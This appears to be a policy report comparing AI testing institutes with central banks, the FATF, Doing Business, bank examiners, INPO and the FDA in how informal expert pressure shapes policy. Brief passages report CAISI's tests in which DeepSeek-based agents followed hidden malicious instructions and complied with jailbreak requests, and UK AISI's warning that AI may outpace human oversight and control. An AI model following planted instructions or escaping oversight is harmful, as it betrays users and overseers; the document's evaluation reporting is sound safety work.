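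Kendall and Jarvis's letter to businesses also shows how a finding can change as it moves up through a government. In December 2025, DSIT reported that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. UK AISI later shortened this estimate to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The letter said that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. Readers could easily have taken this to mean that AI as a whole was improving at that rate, which UK AISI had not measured.

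The Bank of England convened a group of banks and officials on 22 April to discuss Mythos, and the group declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). At the request of the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities (CMS, *AI and Cyber Risk*, 2026). On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned financial firms that current models could already outperform a skilled human attacker. They wanted firms to fix more software flaws, and fix them faster, to check their suppliers and to make sure that directors understood the risk. They added in a footnote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations".

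UK AISI's tests reached these authorities. Bailey cited its evaluation of GPT-5.5 in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee (Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, judged in a July report that advances in AI since December had increased cyber risks to financial stability. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, noted that the Bank drew on UK AISI's testing in that report and confirmed a forthcoming consultation on how firms manage cyber risk. The Bank, unlike UK AISI, can give banks orders, so UK AISI's test results may end up in rules that firms must follow.

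The additional effect of UK AISI's tests is harder to establish. American and Canadian authorities reacted to Mythos just as fast, apparently on the basis of Anthropic's own announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summoned the heads of the largest banks, and that the Bank of Canada met its country's banks that same week. Britain would probably have held meetings and issued warnings without UK AISI, but the institute's tests let officials rely on something other than Anthropic's description of its own product.

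A British law lets the Treasury bring important suppliers to the financial system, such as cloud and AI companies, under direct supervision. The Bank of England's tests of AI risks did not hurry the Treasury into using this power. In April the Treasury Committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused", and its chair, Meg Hillier, said she could not understand the delay. A minister replied that the government expected to make its first decisions during 2026, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*.

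### The letter to the prime minister

UK AISI has unusually good access to the prime minister's office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has split her time between the institute and 10 Downing Street since August 2025, and reports directly to the prime minister as AI adviser (UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025)). One of its two directors, Henry de Zoete, advised former prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI. An earlier interim director had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that contains the NCSC. When ministers gave the institute its present name in February 2025, they told it to build on the NCSC's expertise and to work with the Home Office and defence scientists, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

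On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The next day Burnham read their main conclusion to a committee of MPs, which was that UK AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes another warning, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

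The institute's letter to Burnham was a confidential briefing, and it became public because he asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

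Other events added to the letter's effect. The week before, a cyberattack had knocked some services of the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes one commentator who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI. The Financial Times considered AI "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, though by September he had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table.

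Most of what Burnham announced also required fairly little of the government or AI companies. A committee and a summit agenda commit the government only to talking, and he asked companies to be transparent without proposing to require it. The cyber security bill he promised to pass was already before Parliament in April. The recent Budget put another £500 million into AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but it came before UK AISI's letter. The letter is good evidence that expert advice can change what a prime minister talks about. It would be better evidence of influence over policy if Burnham gave up something he wanted or imposed a duty on companies he hoped to attract.

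### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Government officials have used CAISI's reports most visibly when the findings suited a policy they already favoured. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to evaluate leading Chinese models, including for signs that they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

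Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick immediately cited CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But Texas, the US Navy and parts of Lutnick's own department had restricted DeepSeek on official devices months earlier, mostly because they worried about data going to China. CAISI gave these restrictions a better technical basis, though there is little sign that it caused them.

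A government can still gain a lot from this kind of work. A ban based on measured security flaws is easier to defend than one based on suspicion, and easier to lift when a later model fixes the flaws. The danger is that an institute learns which findings ministers welcome. Officials had no reason to resist CAISI's figures on hidden instructions, but those figures concern a real security problem for any buyer and should not be dismissed because a politician found them useful.

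### CAISI and the June export controls

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were a harder test, because senior officials disagreed about what to do. CAISI's tests of the model seem to have had little influence. Politico did not list CAISI's head, Chris Fall, among the officials who took part in the White House's first discussions. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

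The argument over lifting the controls was also largely among officials above CAISI. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Transformer, which reported this, also said that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the government's voluntary standards for models, so it may have more influence on routine matters than in a crisis.

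Congress could strengthen CAISI's position by passing the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the centre a statutory basis and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending rule currently allows. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Legal status would make it harder for a White House to sideline or abolish the centre, and might help it recruit, but would not require a treasury secretary to read its results before making a decision.

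UK AISI seems to have had more influence than CAISI mainly because its staff had regular access to the prime minister and could publish. In June, CAISI had no such access, could not publish, and controlled nothing that the people making the decision needed.

### The European Central Bank's letters

The European Central Bank (ECB) did control funding that governments needed for their banks. In November 2010, depositors were withdrawing money from Irish banks, which had borrowed well over €100 billion from the ECB and the Irish central bank to stay open. Part of this was emergency lending by the Irish central bank, and the ECB's Governing Council could stop that lending with a two-thirds vote.

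On 19 November the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, wrote to Ireland's finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that the council would authorise more emergency lending only if Ireland made four written commitments. The government had to promise to ask for an international rescue, accept budget cuts and reforms as part of it, put new capital into the banks and guarantee repayment of the emergency loans. Ireland applied for a rescue two days later.

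Few examples of informal pressure contain such an open threat, but it is unclear how much the letter itself changed. Trichet had already warned Lenihan in October that the ECB could not support Irish banks indefinitely. European and IMF officials had started talks in Dublin the day before Trichet sent the letter, and the governor of the Irish central bank had said on the radio that he expected a loan of tens of billions. The letter probably fixed the timing and ended any hope of holding out for better terms.

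The letters to Italy and Spain, both dated 5 August 2011, did not state the threat. Investors were selling the two countries' bonds, and only the ECB could buy enough to stop the fall in prices. Trichet and Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, asked Silvio Berlusconi's government to balance its budget by 2013, a year earlier than planned. They also wanted it to make dismissals easier, open up local services to competition, tighten pensions and consider cutting public sector pay. They even suggested making the changes by decree, which parliament would ratify by the end of September.

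Trichet and the governor of the Bank of Spain asked José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero's government for further savings and looser labour rules, including firm-level wage bargaining. Neither letter made bond purchases conditional on the measures it requested. The ECB began buying Italian and Spanish bonds three days later, on 8 August, after both governments had announced new plans. By the end of 2012 it held about €103 billion of Italian bonds and €44 billion of Spanish bonds.

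Within about a week, Italy's government adopted a decree that brought forward its deadline for balancing the budget. Italy's borrowing costs fell from above 6% to about 5%, and the government then began to weaken some of the measures. The ECB had less leverage once it started buying Italian bonds, because stopping would have set off the panic it was trying to prevent. Italy passed its large pension reform only in December, after markets had pushed its borrowing costs above 7% and Berlusconi had resigned. Because the ECB's advice came with money and panicked markets were pushing in the same direction, nobody can measure the letter's effect separately.

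The public learned of the requests late. The newspaper Corriere della Sera printed the Italian letter after eight weeks, and Zapatero included the Spanish one in a 2013 memoir. The ECB refused to release the Irish letter even after the European Ombudsman asked it to. It published the letter only in November 2014, after the Irish Times had obtained a copy.

Many critics accepted that the ECB could set conditions for its lending but thought these went too far. A central bank has no obvious expertise in how a country should organise its local services. Mario Monti, an economist who became Italy's prime minister that November, compared the outside authorities to a *podestà forestiero*, the foreign governor whom medieval Italian cities sometimes brought in. Trichet's defenders replied that the ECB was lending enormous sums to banks and governments whose ability to repay was in doubt, so it could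 reasonably ask how they planned to recover.

The ECB's legal powers gave it wide discretion. *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster, 2025) points out that the ECB's statute requires "adequate" collateral for loans without defining the word, and lets a two-thirds majority of the bank's council choose other methods as it sees fit. The paper also describes how independent central banks spread responsibility so widely that nobody accepts it. The letters had a similar effect, because a finance minister could blame the ECB for the cuts, and the ECB could answer that an elected government had adopted them.

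### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Paris-based group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It does not lend money, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to following its standards. Experts from other countries visit each one, test its laws and enforcement, and publish an assessment. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF agrees an action plan with it and puts it on a public list of countries under increased monitoring, known as the grey list. The country leaves the list when it has finished the plan and inspectors have confirmed the changes on site.

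The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets most of its leverage from banks. A payment from a country on its lists may need extra checks, and a bank that handles dirty money can face very large fines at home, so some banks turn the business down. EU law also requires extra checks on customers from countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's. The FATF does not ask banks to cut off grey-listed countries.

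Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold measured the effect of grey-listing for the IMF in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They compared capital flows into 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. Grey-listing reduced inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, mainly bank lending, by 3.6%. They estimated each figure separately, so the parts do not add up to the total.

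That is a very large effect, and probably an upper estimate, because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, which may lose investors for other reasons at about the same time. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) looked at payments between banks instead and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer but sent no fewer. Earlier research on the FATF's blacklists found little average effect on bank flows. Markets seem to react to the grey list, but perhaps less than the best-known estimate suggests.

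Governments act as if being listed matters. Pakistan completed 34 action items between 2018 and 2022 to get off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, during a period that included a change of prime minister and much domestic argument. Julia Morse, a political scientist, found that listed countries were quicker to pass adequate laws against terrorist financing, and that the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance. Her comparison supports the claim that the experts' leverage comes from markets better than any single case could, because the countries faced the same experts and standards but differed in how exposed they were to financial markets.

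### The rise and fall of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business reports scored countries on how easy their rules made it to start a company, get a building permit or enforce a contract. From 2005 the Bank combined the scores into a single ranking, which grew to cover 190 economies. A poor rank did not cut off a country's loans, though an American aid agency used some of the data to decide which countries qualified for its grants. Governments cared about the ranking mostly because they thought investors were reading it.

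Some governments set explicit targets for their place in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2012 Vladimir Putin signed a decree calling for Russia to rise from 120th to 20th by 2018, and it reached 28th in the 2020 edition. India rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years under a prime minister who had promised to get it into the top 50. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined more than 180 countries and found that they reformed more once the Bank began ranking them publicly, and that they chose reforms that would improve their rank. It also reports an experiment in which professional investors changed their view of a country's prospects when they saw its rank.

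The effect on real investment is less certain. Dinuk Jayasuriya (2011), writing for the World Bank, found that a better rank was associated with more foreign investment on average, but the link was unclear among developing countries. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) showed that the official time needed for a permit had little relation to how long firms actually waited. A government could raise its rank by changing the rules that the Bank measured, while businesses went on making private deals with officials.

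The ranking's influence also gave governments a reason to put pressure on the Bank. China was on course to fall to 85th in the 2018 edition when the Bank was seeking a capital increase that needed Chinese support. After pressure from senior management, staff changed the data and China stayed at 78th, according to an investigation by WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired. The investigators also found improper changes to data on Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and by then the head of the IMF, denied putting improper pressure on staff. The IMF's board kept her in her job because it found the evidence inconclusive. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021. Its replacement, which first appeared in 2024, has no overall ranking.

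### Which AI evaluators have this kind of leverage

The three older cases support the claim, with some qualifications. Ireland was already close to asking for a rescue, so even an extreme threat may have affected little more than the timing. With Doing Business, governments' belief that investors would respond mattered more than any proven response. These cases are also famous partly because the pressure was so strong. When a minister quietly accepts advice, there is no leaked letter or capital flight to study, so the record probably understates what experts achieve without leverage.

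British ministers acted on UK AISI's findings even though the institute could not withhold funding or market access. But the ministers were already frightened, and they mostly took steps that were easy to take. It seems that good evidence can persuade a government that is undecided or inclined to act, and that leverage becomes important when the government would rather refuse.

| Evaluator | Does it control something a government needs? | Do markets punish governments on its verdict? |
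|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Partly: rare test results, but ministers fund it and choose its leaders | No, though the Bank of England uses its findings |
| CAISI | Partly: similar results, with weaker access to decision-makers | No |
| METR, Apollo Research and Irregular | Only expertise that governments could also hire | No |
| Gray Swan and the Future of Life Institute | No | No: they score models or companies, not countries |

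No AI evaluator fully meets either condition. UK AISI comes closest to the first because ministers would struggle to replace its technical staff quickly. It may have more leverage over other governments than over its own, since Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to countries without a comparable institute. That offer is unlikely to sway Washington. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

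The second condition would require something like the grey list. Evaluators would grade how well countries oversee AI, and banks or insurers would charge more to do business in countries with low grades. Nobody has built such a system. Even for companies, financial markets have not obviously reacted to test results. When AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, the Bank of England attributed the fall to doubts about the companies' earnings and investment plans, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*.

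The labs meet the first condition much better than the evaluators do, because governments want the labs' models and evaluators cannot work without them. In October 2026, after the dispute over access to Anthropic's newest model, Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation again, including one of Google's Gemini 4 models. After talks with the US government, he was confident that this would continue. But he conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any such arrangement was.

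## What informal pressure has achieved in banking, nuclear power and drug regulation

The AI testing institutes are too new to show how years of informal pressure affect an industry. Banks, nuclear plants and drug companies have been under such pressure for decades, and researchers and auditors have checked some of the results. Most of the bodies that applied the pressure could fall back on formal powers. The exception is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private evaluator that could not order plants to do anything. It is the most similar to METR or Apollo Research, although the firms it inspected were also its members.

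### Why firms follow guidance they could ignore

Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people about why firms follow agency guidance. Most were officials or people who worked for or represented regulated firms. He did the study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), he argues that firms obey mainly because of their relationship with the regulator, and much less because of the guidance's legal status.

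A drug company that needs FDA approval for its next product gains little from proving that guidance is not binding, because the argument could delay the approval. A bank sees the same examiners year after year and wants them to be reasonable about hundreds of small judgements. Some firms comply because defending an enforcement case would be expensive even if they won. Large firms also employ compliance staff, some of them former employees of the regulator, who tend to treat guidance as the standard that a responsible company meets.

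Parrillo also found that officials often apply non-binding guidance so rigidly that it can become something like a rule, even though they don't intend that. Considering an exception takes staff time, and firms that have followed the guidance complain if a competitor gets permission not to.

He did not choose his interviewees at random, and people may not know exactly why their own company complied. For banks, researchers can check such explanations against records of what the banks lent and bought.

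### The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans

A leveraged loan is a large loan to a company that will have a lot of debt relative to its income, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the three main US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance on these loans. Under the guidance, debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation was a concern in most industries. Examiners would also consider whether the borrower could repay at least half its debt within five to seven years.

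The regulators had plenty of leverage over banks because their examiners could criticise individual loans and begin enforcement action if they found a bank's practices unsafe. They had no such leverage over investment funds and other nonbank lenders.

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the leveraged lending guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it. They did so by publishing answers to frequently asked questions in November 2014, about 20 months after issuing the guidance. Banks may have needed the extra detail to know what to change, or they may have been waiting to see whether the regulators were serious. Private warnings may also have contributed to the timing, since the Wall Street Journal reported in 2014 that the Federal Reserve had told Credit Suisse to fix problems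 with its leveraged lending immediately.

Much of the lending then moved to nonbanks. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer standards than banks. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. If so, some of the risk that regulators had pushed out of the banks returned through these loans, where it was harder to see.

The guidance also had a legal problem. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send every new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can overturn it. The regulators never sent this guidance. Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether they should have sent it. The agencies argued that the document stated that it was not a rule and bound nobody. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to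 Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) found that an agency's label does not determine whether a document is a rule under the Act, and that the Act covers general statements of policy as well as binding rules.

GAO found that the guidance was a rule only for the purposes of the Act, which meant Congress should have had a chance to reject it. GAO agreed with the regulators that the guidance did not create a "binding norm" or decide the outcome of any examination.

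The OCC and the FDIC kept the guidance for another eight years and withdrew it on 5 December 2025. In their joint statement (OCC, 2025), they called it overly restrictive, said it had pushed lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter" and cited GAO's finding. Each bank now decides what counts as a leveraged loan. The two agencies promised to seek public comment before issuing any future guidance on the subject. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn the guidance at the time, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

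On balance, the regulators changed how big banks behaved, which was all they had leverage to change. It is much less clear that they made the financial system safer.

### Government debt in the euro crisis

Governments also press banks, sometimes to help themselves. During the euro crisis, investors lost confidence in the debt of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and banks in those countries bought more of it. Many people suspected "moral suasion", meaning that ministers or officials had pressed the banks to help. This is hard to confirm because such requests leave few records and the banks had other reasons to buy. For example, the bonds paid high interest, which might tempt a weak bank to gamble on them.

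Ongena, Popov and Van Horen, in *The invisible hand of the government*, used the dates when government bonds mature to separate these explanations. A government has to borrow again when its old bonds mature, and earlier governments usually fixed those dates years before. The amount maturing varies a lot from month to month. Italy had €62.7 billion maturing in September 2011 and only €15.7 billion in October. If officials were pressing banks, they had most reason to do so in months when more debt matured, and domestic banks were more likely to comply than foreign ones.

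The study followed 46 domestic and 14 foreign banks in the five countries from January 2009 to September 2012. In crisis months when a government had more debt than usual to replace, domestic banks increased their holdings of its bonds by 7.1 percentage points relative to foreign banks. This gap did not appear before the crisis or in countries with sound finances. The banks also did not buy more foreign government bonds or private debt in the same months, as they might have if they had just wanted more bonds.

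The effect was strongest at small banks, banks with little capital or ready cash, and banks that had already received government help. State ownership and political connections made no difference. Ongena and colleagues conclude that weak banks were repaying a favour or hoping for one.

This is careful work, but it infers pressure from purchases, without direct evidence of a request. Domestic banks also had a selfish reason to buy in the heavy months. A failed bond auction would have raised borrowing costs for both the government and the banks, and weak banks could least afford the increase. Some of the 7.1 points may therefore reflect banks protecting themselves without being asked.

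The purchases helped governments borrow but tied the banks more closely to them. Domestic banks in the five countries came to hold about 9% of their assets in their own government's debt. A government in trouble could then bring down its banks, and the cost of rescuing them could bring down the government.

### Silicon Valley Bank and its 31 open findings

When American bank examiners want a bank to fix something, they send it written findings known as matters requiring attention. These are confidential and less formal than an enforcement order, but examiners expect the bank to act on them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed on 10 March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April.

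The bank had grown from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion in two years, mostly on deposits from technology companies and their investors. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In November 2021 the Federal Reserve's examiners issued six findings on how the bank was preparing for a loss of cash, but rated its liquidity as satisfactory. When the bank's model showed too much risk from rising interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions.

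Supervisors downgraded the bank's management in the summer of 2022 and began to prepare an agreement that would have required improvements. They had not finished it by the following March, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next morning.

The Federal Reserve's review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also found that supervisors were slow to see how serious the problems were and, once they did, slow to insist on repairs. It described a shift towards gathering more evidence before acting and reducing the burden on banks. The supervisors had formal tools but kept writing findings instead of using them.

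Confidentiality made the delay easier. Investors and depositors could not react to warnings they had not seen, so only examiners put pressure on the bank's managers. But examiners have good reason to keep such warnings secret, since a published warning about a bank's cash could start the run they are trying to prevent.

### The letters asking banks to pause crypto plans

The FDIC acted much faster on cryptocurrency. In April 2022 it asked the banks it supervises to report any crypto activities they had or were planning. Between March 2022 and May 2023 it also sent 25 letters to 24 of them, asking them to pause, or at least not expand, their crypto activities while it reviewed the risks.

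One letter, which the FDIC (2025) released with names removed, shows what this was like for one bank. In May 2021 the bank first described its plan to let customers buy, hold and sell Bitcoin through a mobile app. It sent more documents in April and June 2022 and had begun testing by August. On 21 October the FDIC requested that the bank "refrain from providing this service to its customers" until the agency had completed its review. In the letter, the FDIC gave no date for finishing the review, mentioned no penalty for refusing, and told the bank's directors that they could not disclose the letter.

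The FDIC's inspector general criticised the process while it was still going on. FDIC OIG's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023) found that the agency had not set a timetable for answering the banks, defined what would end a review, or finished assessing how serious the risks were. The inspector general did not dispute that the risks could be serious, and the total value of crypto assets had fallen by 60% between November 2021 and April 2023.

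The letters became public because a research firm working for Coinbase, a crypto exchange, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In February 2025 the FDIC released 175 more documents, 111 of them about banks other than the original 24. Its acting chairman, Travis Hill, reported that requests from these banks had almost always met resistance, including months of silence, and that most of the banks "simply stopped trying". Hill was a longstanding critic of the policy and had just taken charge of ending it. The crash in crypto prices must also have deterred some banks, and nobody has measured its effect separately from that of the FDIC's resistance.

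According to Keely (2025), in *FDIC 'Pause' Letters Focused On Banks' Crypto Activity*, the FDIC used the pause letters to stop banks from developing certain crypto products but did not question ordinary services to crypto companies in them. The letters are still sometimes cited as proof that regulators ordered banks to drop crypto companies as customers. Arguably, the FDIC should have questioned the ordinary services rather than the products. Signature Bank, which it supervised, had taken a large share of its deposits from crypto companies, and it failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

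### How the crypto letters and the bank failures changed supervision

The FDIC dropped its request for advance notice of crypto plans in March 2025. The bank regulators also stopped criticizing banks for "reputation risk", the risk that a bank's lawful activities or customers could give it a bad name. They were still deleting mentions of it from joint documents in June 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026).

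The broadest change, a rule from the OCC and the FDIC, took effect on 2 November 2026. Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention only if a practice has broken a banking law or falls short of prudent standards in a way that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. They must also explain their basis to the bank. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) adds that examiners may still offer informal "supervisory observations" about smaller weaknesses, but the bank decides whether to act on them. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but it adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

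Supporters and critics of the rule can both point to Silicon Valley Bank. The two agencies argue in the rule's preamble (Federal Register, 2026) that the failures of 2023 show why examiners should concentrate on material financial risks instead of paperwork. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures often give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies rejected this as inconsistent with their experience, but the findings on Silicon Valley Bank's cash planning were partly about procedures, and they identified the weakness that destroyed the bank. An examiner could probably still issue those findings under the new rule, but might spend longer proving the likely harm, when supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had already spent too long gathering proof.

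### Nuclear plants and their private inspector

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their nuclear plants, because they feared that a second accident anywhere could end the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this idea.

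INPO sends a team, including staff from other companies' plants, to watch how each plant runs. It gives the company a confidential report and a rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. In Rees's account, the ratings had force because INPO shared them with the chief executives of all the companies at a private annual meeting, where an executive whose plant had done badly had to face peers who knew it. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership, and a bad rating could raise a company's premiums.

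Informal pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, criticised the plant's management, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then became much more forceful, and its president told the company's board that the problems came from senior management and that the recovery plan did not deal with them. The company's two top executives left soon afterwards, and the plant restarted in 1989.

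INPO understood what was wrong at Peach Bottom before the shutdown, but the company's leaders tolerated its disapproval until the NRC closed the plant. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the NRC's backing, and the sequence of events supports him. The NRC's order only stopped the reactors, though, and INPO's criticism helped decide who would run the company when they restarted.

The evidence on safety as a whole is encouraging but weak. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, though, so there are no plants outside it for comparison. The decline may also reflect the NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and the money companies lose whenever a reactor stops. INPO's peer pressure probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

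Some problems also went undetected despite good relations within the industry. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years, while both INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to give healthy animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. This encourages resistant bacteria, including some that infect people. In 1977 the FDA proposed to withdraw approval for growth-promoting uses of penicillin and tetracyclines, but industry and Congress resisted. The agency never held the required hearings and abandoned the proposals in 2011.

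In December 2013, the FDA issued Guidance 213, in which it asked drug makers to remove growth promotion from the labels of antibiotics that are also important in human medicine. It also asked them to put the remaining uses in feed and water under a vet's control. The FDA gave the companies three years and said it would consider formal action against any that did not comply. All 26 companies agreed.

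The request was voluntary only for the drug makers. American law does not allow farmers to put a drug in feed for a purpose not listed on its label, so once the 26 companies the FDA had persuaded changed their labels, it became illegal for any livestock farm in the country to use these antibiotics to promote growth. A separate, binding rule set out how vets had to authorise the drugs in feed.

The FDA's annual reports show what happened to sales of medically important antibiotics for food animals:

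| Year | Sales (million kg) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.7 | +2% |
| 2016 | 8.4 | –14% |
| 2017 | 5.6 | –33% |
| 2018 | 6.0 | +9% |

Some of the one-third fall in sales in 2017, the first year after the deadline, might have happened without the FDA's request. Sales had already started to fall in 2016, and McDonald's, Tyson and other large food companies were cutting antibiotics from their chicken at about the same time because customers wanted them to.

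But consumer pressure can't explain most of the drop in drug sales. Chickens accounted for only about 6% of sales in 2016, while cattle and pigs made up about 80%. Sales for cattle and pigs each fell by about 35% in 2017, although shoppers had put much less pressure on beef and pork. The timing and pattern suggest that the new labels and the vets' role caused most of the drop. The effects of these two changes are harder to separate. The drug industry had long maintained that growth promotion was a small part of total use. If that was true, requiring a vet's approval must have mattered more than banning growth promotion.

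Critics also point out that sales figures do not measure how farmers use the drugs. Many antibiotics remained approved for preventing disease, some with no limit on how long an animal could receive them. A farmer could have kept giving much the same doses for a different stated reason. The fall in sales shows that this was not the usual response, but the small rebound in 2018 suggests the easiest reductions came first.

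### How far these results carry over to AI

The FDA's request had advantages that an AI evaluator could partly copy. It went to a few companies whose compliance controlled what everyone downstream could do. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, and a safeguard that a lab builds into a model reaches all the customers who use it through the lab's own service. The FDA also asked for a specific change to the wording of a label by a set date. UK AISI's jailbreak reports are similarly specific, and OpenAI worked on those it received for GPT-5.6. A general request to make a model safer would probably fare more like the leveraged-lending guidance did in its first 20 months.

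Apart from the EU AI Office, the AI institutes lack the FDA's power to act if a company refuses. A lab that refuses a CAISI request has to guess how likely a penalty is, while the drug makers knew roughly what the FDA would do.

INPO's reliance on knowledge and embarrassment makes it an attractive model for the labs, but they compete with one another more than the electricity companies of the 1980s did. Those companies mostly had their own territories, so a chief executive could help a struggling plant, or let another company's engineers inspect his own, without losing business. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and a bad private rating would be valuable to a competitor. Gray Swan's tracker uses that rivalry by publishing its scores. Public scores may push labs harder than private ones, but they also give a lab more reason to dispute them and less reason to be frank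 with whoever produces them.

The labs also depend on each other's conduct to some extent. The export controls on Anthropic's models were a warning to OpenAI, and a serious accident with one lab's model would probably bring rules for all of them. The electricity companies, though, paid for an inspector only after the Three Mile Island accident. The labs have had alarming tests and some real incidents, but so far nothing that most of them regard as a threat to the whole industry.

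Pressure on AI labs can easily shift risky activity to developers it doesn't reach, as pressure on banks shifted leveraged lending to nonbank lenders. A request to a lab that cooperates with evaluators doesn't affect developers that don't cooperate, including those whose models anyone can download. Delaying the most capable models may still give defenders some extra months, which matter more in cybersecurity than in lending. A lab that agrees to postpone a release can also keep using the model internally, including for research on its next one, a gap that had no equivalent in banking. An evaluator that asks only about release dates would miss this internal use.

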